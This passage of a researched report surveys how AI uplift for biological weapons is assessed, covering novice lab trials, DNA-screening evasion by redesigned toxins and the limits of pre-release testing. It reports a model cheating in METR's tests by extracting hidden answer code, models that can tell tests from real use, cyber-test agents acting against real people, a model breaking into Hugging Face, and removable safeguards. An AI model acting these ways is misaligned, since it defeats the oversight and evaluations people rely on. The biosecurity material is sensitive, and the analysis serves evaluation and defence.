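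For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. The researchers also combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

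Almost everyone had expected a bigger effect. Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts before the results were known:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work was to learn. Experts had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

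After hearing the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. But they predicted that only 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

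### How many people a trial needs

AI may have made a difference that Active Site's trial failed to detect. When only about one person in twenty succeeds, even a large trial produces few successes, and chance differences in a few people's results can hide a real effect.

Suppose that 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI and 10 per cent succeed with it. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists, which they call 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of people needed:

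people per group = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the success rate without AI, b is the rate with it and m is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With a at 0.05, b at 0.10 and m at 0.075, the sum is:

(0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 434.4

The trial would need 435 people in each group, or 870 in total. Bigger effects are much easier to find:

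| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |

Active Site tested only for an improvement, not for a change in either direction. That would reduce the number of people needed to detect a doubling to about 343 per group, which is still more than four times as many as it had. The organisers had expected many more people to succeed, 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and their trial was big enough to detect a gap that large.

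The researchers calculated that, with the success rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result ranges from AI users succeeding a quarter as often as the comparison group to succeeding 2.6 times as often.

With 77 people in a group, the trial would very probably have detected a fivefold increase, from 5 to 25 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. It is still unknown whether they doubled a small chance of success, but a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried.

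Researchers can get more information without recruiting hundreds more people by giving participants longer, so that more of them succeed, or by scoring each stage separately. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting everyone attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. In Active Site's trial, participants who failed to grow the cells could not try to produce the virus, so the result for the later task came from a smaller and more skilled group.

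### The argument about tacit knowledge

Some historians of weapons programmes would expect the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), argue that governments exaggerate what people can do with published science and bought equipment. Biological work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pick up from colleagues over years and which is easily lost when a team breaks up.

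The Soviet programme had thousands of scientists and almost unlimited money, but transferring a production process to a new plant took years and needed experienced staff as well as documents. Iraq's programme struggled to turn its research into effective weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training, and it tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. Those attempts killed no one, and its deadly attacks used sarin, a chemical weapon.

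Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is partly about management. A secret programme separates its scientists so that none of them knows too much, but this also stops them from learning from one another. A small group in hiding has the same problem and can't easily ask outsiders for help.

These cases are few, and each has other possible explanations. Aum, for example, was badly run in many ways that had little to do with biology. According to the FBI, one person sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need a large organisation. But the FBI's suspect was an army scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years, so the case also supports the view that experience matters.

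The main reply is that AI can now do part of an experienced colleague's job. Someone whose experiment fails can describe the problem, send a photograph and get a suggestion within seconds, at any hour and without making a supervisor suspicious. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this ability. The analysis Chan and colleagues cite, which calls the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated, also argues that current models can accurately guide a user through the whole process of rebuilding a live human virus. No trial has shown whether a novice could follow that guidance.

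Active Site's results partly support each side. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells, a skill the organisers had expected to depend on a mentor. People can evidently learn some of what experts call tacit knowledge from videos and practice. The models' most obvious failures were also unrelated to manual skill. They often recommended the wrong sequences and materials when participants tried to assemble DNA. Better models could correct such mistakes, and the results on ABC-Bench suggest that they may already have.

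Other findings support the sceptics. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. Two in five AI users never sent a model a photograph, perhaps the easiest way to get help with something they could see but not describe. Novices also have trouble noticing wrong answers, so they can lose a week following advice that an expert would quickly correct.

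Tacit knowledge was therefore a barrier for novices in 2025, but probably a lower one than the historical cases suggest. Those cases also involve work that no AI trial has covered. Active Site's participants didn't have to buy materials in secret, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. None of the laboratory trials tested large-scale production or delivery, the stages where several historical programmes had trouble.

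### Trials of last year's models

A trial takes so long that its models are out of date when the results appear. The table lists what each one tested.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023 | No significant difference in plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | GPT-4 | Small, non-significant gain on written tasks |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Claude Opus 4 | Scores for plans about 2.5 times as high |
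| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people | OpenAI's o1 | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 people | Mainly models of early to mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.16 times as accurate on written problems |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 people | Models of mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
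| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people | An unreleased model | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |

Participants in Active Site's trial had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. By November 2026, the free models in Reflection AI's comparison probably had at least as much virology knowledge as the best model available when the trial began. No published laboratory trial has tested a model from 2026. The finding that AI gave novices little practical help is therefore more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

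The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, but a company usually has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti helped to run the trial, notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was under way. Money was less of a problem than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions.

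METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to find out which quick tests predict practical success. Companies could then rely on those tests for models they release between trials. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so including several companies' models would cost little more. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using trials to develop tests. If novices keep failing because a model misdescribes their equipment, for example, researchers could test every later model for that mistake.

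There is a larger gap in the evidence on people who already have some training. Companies' upper thresholds are about teams of experts, but the published laboratory trials have all used novices. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who edited genes with the help of an AI system, though without a comparison group. Anthropic has found that biologists with doctorates write better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but even the best plans were not fully workable. A laboratory trial with such people would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score an attempt at something new. The organisers would also have to avoid helping to develop something dangerous.

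METR's schedule also assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial shows that a model helps people more than expected. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so it would need the trial results first.

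## Judging advances in synthetic biology and biological design tools

When a team builds a virus from DNA it bought, or a program designs a protein that doesn't exist in nature, someone has to judge whether the result brings a weapon closer. There is no number for this, as there is when researchers score an AI model's answers or count how many novices finish a task with its help. Experts usually work through an agreed set of factors, so they can see where they disagree.

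### The National Academies' four factors

The best known set comes from the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018). The US Department of Defense had asked the Academies how much it should worry about synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms to give them new abilities. A committee of scientists judged each possible misuse on four factors:

- usability of the technology, including its cost, how easy it is to use and how fast it is improving
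- usability as a weapon, meaning whether someone could produce and deliver the result, how many people it would harm and how predictable it would be
- requirements of actors, such as expertise, money and an organisation big enough for others to notice
- potential for mitigation, or how well defenders could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and treat the victims

The committee ranked the capabilities by discussing and comparing them rather than by adding up scores, so capabilities could rank high for different reasons. Re-creating known viruses ranked near the top because the technology was already easy to use. Using microbes to make harmful chemicals inside the human body also ranked high because existing defences were not designed for it, even though biologists understood it much less well.

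For each capability, the committee named the bottleneck and the kind of result that would show the bottleneck was easing. The table lists some of these.

| Capability | Concern in 2018 | Bottleneck | Development to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creating a known virus | High | Getting live virus from a synthetic genome ("booting") | Demonstrations with synthetic viral genomes |
| Making existing bacteria more dangerous | High | Engineering complex traits | Better knowledge of what produces those traits |
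| Making harmful chemicals inside the body | High | Limited understanding of the microbes that live there | Better knowledge of how microbes settle in a host |
| Making existing viruses more dangerous | Moderate to high | Limits on how a viral genome can change, and complex traits | Larger changes to viral genomes that still work |
| Re-creating a known bacterium | Lower | Making very long DNA, and booting | Demonstrations with synthetic bacterial genomes |
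| Creating a new pathogen | Lower | Little knowledge of what makes a genome viable | Better knowledge of those requirements |

This list of developments is the most useful part of the framework for tracking, because the committee stated in advance what should change its assessment. An official can compare a new paper with the list without redoing the whole assessment. The committee also marked the developments it expected commercial demand to drive. A drug company may remove a bottleneck without anyone there thinking about weapons.

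However, the ranking is only relative. It shows that re-creating viruses deserved more attention in 2018 than creating new ones, but not how likely either was. The committee also set no level of concern at which the department had to act.

### Horsepox, from bought DNA

In 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, alarmed governments by making live poliovirus from DNA it had ordered, without starting from a natural virus. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, described the work as a warning that terrorists could do the same. Virologists were less surprised than the public. Scientists had by then been building viruses from published sequences for well over a decade, and Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the underlying method back to 1981. In 2003 another American team made ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria,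 in two weeks, and in 2005 scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus.

David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, and his colleagues made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox that most experts believed extinct. According to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, the work took about six months and cost about $100,000, and the main delay was waiting for a company to make the DNA. Until then, smallpox had seemed out of reach because its genome is about 25 times as long as poliovirus's and has features that are hard to copy.

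This is strong evidence on the first of the four factors, usability of the technology, because a project that experts had thought infeasible cost about as much as employing one researcher for a year.

The evidence about the skills and facilities actors need is weaker. Epstein and colleagues think many molecular biologists could carry out the method, while Evans's team thought few people had the necessary facilities. The experiment can't settle this because only specialists in this family of viruses attempted it.

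Horsepox would make a poor weapon, so the worry was that the same approach would probably also produce smallpox. The team did not test that and learned nothing about large-scale production or delivery, though both matter less for a disease that spreads from person to person.

Smallpox looks easier to mitigate than most diseases, at least in rich countries. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, notes that the United States aims to stockpile enough vaccine for well over 300 million people, but most other national stockpiles are small. Since 2004, American law has also punished unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus with at least 25 years in prison.

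The authorities learned of the result from the scientists themselves, who informed the World Health Organization's advisory committee on smallpox research in 2016 (Berger 2024). The committee noted that the laboratory had approached regulators beforehand, but that the regulators might not have fully appreciated what the work meant. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the American company that had funded the work, announced it publicly in March 2017, and a journal published the full method in January 2018. The DNA supplier had handled the sequence before any of these disclosures, but horsepox was not a regulated virus.

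Tonix wanted horsepox to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz found that this plan depended on four doubtful assumptions. One was that doctors needed a safer vaccine, though newer ones already had good safety records. Koblentz's main complaint is that no independent group had weighed the benefits against the risks before the work began.

The 2018 framework would have helped such a group, and it helped people understand the result afterwards. But people can only assess an experiment they have heard about, and a secret weapons programme would not have briefed the World Health Organization or issued a press release.

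### Whether anyone could control it

The National Academies' framework helps officials decide how worried to be, but not whether they can do anything about the technology. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, had addressed both questions in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012).

In Tucker's procedure, assessors first rate the risk of misuse by considering how easy the technology is to get, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon that might happen. If the risk is low, they keep monitoring the technology. If it is higher, they rate how governable the technology is, which depends on whether it consists of equipment or information, how mature it is, how many fields it combines, how fast it is advancing and how many countries have it. They then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of binding laws, voluntary guidelines and professional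 norms, and choose among them.

DNA synthesis does fairly well on governability because it requires machines and chemicals, and a limited number of companies sell long pieces of DNA. Biological design tools, the AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological parts, do badly because they are software, they improve quickly, and anyone can download many of them. A government worried about such a tool may therefore do better to control a later step, such as the purchase of the DNA.

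### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best known warning about design tools is the 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model proposed toxic molecules. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, ran it for a conference on chemical and biological threats. Their model normally penalized molecules for predicted toxicity, and they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

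*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a medical review from October 2026, says the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery model. This reading is narrower and better than that of The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), which overstated the result by calling the model's molecules "40,000 new possible biochemical weapons". Some of the molecules were not new, and the researchers did not make or test any of them, so they did not show that the molecules were toxic.

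The large number of candidates also matters less than it seems to, because a laboratory testing one a day would need about 110 years to test them all, and a poisoner who already knows of one deadly chemical gains little from thousands more. The Ploughshares Monitor itself adds that existing arms control, such as the rules on chemical warfare agents, would limit or prevent the development of some of these weapons. The experiment did not make any chemical easier to produce or deliver, so it changed the assessment of only one of the National Academies' factors, the usability of the technology.

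### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University in California made viruses that their AI models had designed. The models, Evo and Evo 2, learn patterns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns them from text. They generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, using ΦX174 as the starting point. The researchers tested about 300 of the designs, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 produced working viruses.

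This result bears directly on the last row of the 2018 table, new pathogens, which the committee had ranked low partly because biologists knew so little about what makes a genome viable. Biologists still don't know much more, but a model that produces a viable genome about one time in twenty lets them find working ones by trial. The committee had foreseen that some methods could get past a bottleneck without anyone fully understanding it.

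But ΦX174 is about the easiest case. Its genome has some 5,400 letters, compared with 185,000 for smallpox, and biologists have studied it for decades. Chan and colleagues describe later work by Black and colleagues, who found that the working phages generated by Evo 2 closely resembled known ones. Other researchers found that the model's longer sequences do a poor job of reproducing the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

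As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Another team gave the model some of the missing knowledge by training it further on 110 such viruses. The altered model was only modestly good at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. The team therefore showed that the precaution could be reversed, but not that the model could design a dangerous virus.

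*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, records the fear that similar methods could work on small viruses with pandemic potential. Nobody had published such a result by September 2026. In August the researcher who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). This could mean either that the worst thresholds remain uncrossed or that a few dangerous ones have already been crossed.

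Some of the newest work changes who can use the tools. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, designed proteins to bind to chosen targets without human guidance, and that laboratory tests confirmed some of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an association of leading AI companies, describes AI agents that are starting to choose and run specialised biological software. Most novices could not operate design tools themselves, and an agent could remove that obstacle without making the laboratory work easier.

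### Novelty is not danger

Reports about design tools often stress how much their products differ from anything in nature. For example, the protein model ProGen generated working versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that breaks down bacteria, and some shared only 31 per cent of their sequence with natural ones. This result is impressive but poses no threat. Chan and colleagues argue that a new sequence is not dangerous just because it is new. To cause an epidemic, a virus would have to multiply well in people, spread between them, make them ill and get past their immunity, and a design could fail at any of these.

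The critics are right about most of the headlines. A virus also doesn't have to be new to be dangerous, since the ones at the top of the 2018 ranking already exist and have killed people. A tool that helped someone copy one of them would matter more than one that designed many harmless phages.

Anyone tracking biological design tools needs to look for harmful traits in what the tools could help make. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) matches the outcomes that already trigger a risk assessment for US laboratory research with things an AI model might do. Nine outcomes, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment, apply to pathogens or toxins in general. Four more apply to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues would test for these four first because agents that don't spread from person to person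 can do only limited damage.

They prefer this to a list of dangerous organisms. A list gives everyone a clear standard, but it can create false confidence, and biologists increasingly combine parts from different organisms. The only numerical threshold the US government had set for biological models, 10^23 operations, measured none of these traits.

In May 2025 Pannu and colleagues judged that scientists had fully achieved and confirmed only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade existing immunity. Gene therapists want this ability too, because a patient's immune system may destroy the harmless virus that carries the treatment, so even a list of harmful traits isn't enough to tell peaceful work from hostile work.

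Traits are also hard to measure. To confirm that a model can design a more transmissible virus, someone would have to make the virus and see whether it spreads, which could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues want researchers to develop safe substitutes for such experiments. They don't propose specific limits on a model's abilities, but they want developers to decide beforehand how much of an ability is too much and what they will do about it.

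### An index of more than a thousand tools

The most systematic survey of AI-enabled biological tools is the 2025 Global Risk Index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) lists eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties. The researchers found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from published literature, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The tools' developers were in 76 countries.

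From these the researchers picked 367 tools that might be at the frontier, and then 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. They assessed what each of the 57 could contribute to misuse, together with how mature and available it was, and combined the answers into a rating:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
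| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. The researchers found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers were not generally holding back the riskier ones. Academic scientists have good reasons to publish their code, since others can then check it and build on it.

The red share applies only to these 57 tools, which the researchers chose for being advanced, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. Only 13 tools were rated red, and reclassifying two of them would lower the share from 23% to 19%. A red rating is a reason to examine whether a tool works as feared. Zakaria's first use for the index is to choose tools for deeper assessment, and the recommendations include urgently testing the priority ones.

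Any survey of this kind also goes out of date quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before, and Zakaria notes that most of the 57 had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a plan for a permanent successor. Software would search the web for new tools and sort them, and experts would review the ones that looked risky. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the details. Developers would get a calculator for estimating a tool's risk before release, while they can still decide to keep it closed.

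Specialists call this kind of continuous monitoring technology watch. Horizon scanning looks further ahead, for developments that no one is tracking yet. Several smaller efforts do some of both. NTI publishes a horizon scan of AI and biology every few months, and in spring 2026 it reported "steady, incremental progress" since the previous one. A group of German research institutions publishes CNTR Monitor, an annual review of science that matters for peace and security. The 2024 edition, *Perspectives on Dual Use*, covers AI in biology alongside drones and 3D printing.

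A report of steady progress is useful because governments can learn from it that nothing has suddenly changed. But slow progress can also remove a bottleneck, and a reader who sees only the latest scan may not notice how much the tools have improved in three years. Comparing each scan with a fixed list, such as the National Academies' list of bottlenecks, would make that improvement easier to see.

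### What a DNA company can see

A biological design can't infect anyone while it exists only on a computer. To test it, the designer usually has to order DNA, which gives the company supplying it a chance to check the sequence and the customer. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* showed how little companies checked by having a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The piece was harmless, at about 0.04 per cent of the genome, but the story embarrassed the industry. In 2009 five leading companies formed a consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers.

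When screening software finds that an order's closest match is a regulated organism or toxin, an expert reviews the order, and the company may ask the customer to explain it. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, aimed to catch dangerous sequences of 200 letters or more. The 2023 version cut this to 50 and added harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. The change catches more dangerous sequences but makes screening more expensive, because short sequences match harmless organisms more often and the cost of expert review doesn't fall with the price of DNA.

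Two studies have tested how well companies screen DNA orders. In May 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply disguised DNA from which a skilled person could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium replied that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a fair objection if the buyer is an ordinary criminal, who would have no such reputation, but not if the buyer is an insider at a prominent laboratory.

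Novelty does matter in the second study, which was led by Microsoft and published in October 2025. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. A redesigned toxin is no more dangerous than the original, but a program that looks for resemblance to known toxins may miss it. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and an updated version caught all but 3 per cent. They did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would still have been harmful.

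One remedy is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it looks like. In 2010 another National Academies committee concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Such predictions have improved a great deal since, partly because of the same AI models that worry screeners, but Epstein and colleagues report continuing disagreement over which sequences are of concern.

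American rules have meanwhile weakened. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump withdrew it and ordered a replacement within about three months, but none had appeared by June 2026. Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which guidance still applied. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would make screening compulsory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The European Union is considering a similar law, while Britain has issued guidance.

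Some experts think rules requiring companies to screen DNA orders are mostly for show, because universities already supervise risky research. Others support the rules mainly to protect the DNA industry from the scandal that would follow an attack, and a third group fears an engineered pandemic. The case for compulsory screening doesn't depend on that fear being justified. Most large companies already screen orders, so a law would mainly affect those that save money by not doing so. It would not cover a laboratory that makes its own DNA on a benchtop machine unless the machine did the screening.

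Even a perfect match with a database would not show why someone designed a sequence. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design tools keep a record that users can't secretly alter, so that a DNA company could check how a sequence was designed. This could work well for a tool that runs on its developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-source tool could remove the record-keeping code, although a company could still treat a missing record as a reason to ask questions.

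## Why capability is hard to assess before release

AI companies do much of their safety testing in the weeks before they release a model, when they can still add safeguards or hold it back. But these tests can miss abilities the model has, and testers usually can't tell how much they missed.

### Scores that rise with effort

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to get its best performance. They can reword the question, give the model software tools, let it work longer, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the same model later.

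*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI tests, cites work by METR in which elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

Researchers at UK AISI measured one part of this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They let models process far more tokens on each task than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain across six models from raising the token limit.

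| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

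Extra computation doesn't always help. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved when given about 600 times as many tokens as usual. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

The researchers also tested ten models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study did not establish how well they could do. Newer models generally did better at the highest limits. A company that gives every new model the same small limit could therefore underestimate its newest model the most.

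In one test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a million tokens. The same limit would have lowered scores by nearly 12 points on FrontierMath and by almost nothing on HealthBench. Neither benchmark concerned biological weapons, and only rerunning the RNA test with a higher limit would show how much the limit affected the result.

### Days to test a model

Outside testers might notice what a company's own staff missed, but they need enough time. The European Union's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used an AI model to collect published figures on how long testers had, and checked some of them by hand. Most are much shorter:

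| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies don't disclose these times, so those in the table may not be typical. Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, also had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take too long to develop.

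Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on tests they already have. These testers can find obvious problems, but they rarely have time to design a test for the new model or repeat one that went wrong.

Testers' level of access to a model matters as much as the time they have. Testers with what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access can only send the model requests and read its responses. Grey-box access lets them see some of its internal calculations and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter everything. Fine-tuning is especially useful because it can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals.

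Companies have reasons to refuse testers grey-box access. A tester may be able to work out how a company built its model, and one who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies could control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what testers do. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is currently at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

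Good access to a model doesn't guarantee a clear measure of its capability. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR (2026) test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and read its unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

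METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warns the public not to treat such arrangements as formal oversight.

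The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models can increasingly tell tests from real use and may behave differently in the two.

Outside testers can lose access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic described this model and the related Claude Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released.

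Later that month the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The American government dropped its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, but for a few weeks its access to the leading American models depended on a political decision in another country.

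### Harmless stand-ins

Biological tests have to use harmless tasks in place of making a weapon, and testers have to judge how closely each task resembles the actual work.

Amazon's trial used a written plan as a stand-in for real capability. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a weapon agent, a target and the life story of an imaginary attacker, so the trial did not test whether the model would help someone choose an agent or target well.

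A harmless test used as a stand-in for a dangerous task can understate or exaggerate the risk. Novices who fail at a harmless task in eight weeks might succeed at a dangerous one in a year. If a developer has removed dangerous material from the training data, the model may answer ordinary biology questions well and dangerous ones badly, so a test with ordinary questions would exaggerate the risk.

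Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic, because testers can let a model attack a network built for the purpose. But when the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in one such test, because a real attacker would have it, the agents took sustained action against real people in a few runs. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. The new controls make another incident less likely, but an agent with less internet access may show less of what it could do for an attacker.

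### Models in use before release

Testing a model before release may still be too late to prevent harm, because employees often use it first. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems internally than the public can use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first attempt to assess internal AI models at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they were using internally. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents were already doing significant engineering work at AI companies. When the results were easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

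The same gap matters for weapons, although METR's exercise provides little evidence about them because it examined whether agents might act against their developers' wishes. A dishonest employee could use an internal model that doesn't refuse requests, and a thief could copy it. An agent can also do damage by itself, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. A company would have to test for abilities like these during training and again before its staff began using the model, which gives outsiders even less time.

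### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer can't recall an open-weight model or stop people from removing its safeguards, so the developer has to test what the model could do after someone has altered it.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much the safeguards are hiding. It multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions that require similar knowledge:

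effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous questions answered × score on harmless questions

In an invented example, a small model scores 40 per cent on the harmless questions and a large one scores 80 per cent. If both refuse 95 per cent of dangerous questions, their effective capabilities are 2 and 4 per cent, so they look almost equally safe. If someone alters both models to answer 95 per cent of those questions, the figures rise to 38 and 76 per cent. In the two model families that the researchers tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the gap between the safeguarded and altered versions grew with model size. Those models had fairly basic safeguards. Developers have since tried to make safeguards that survive retraining, but later work found these relatively brittle.

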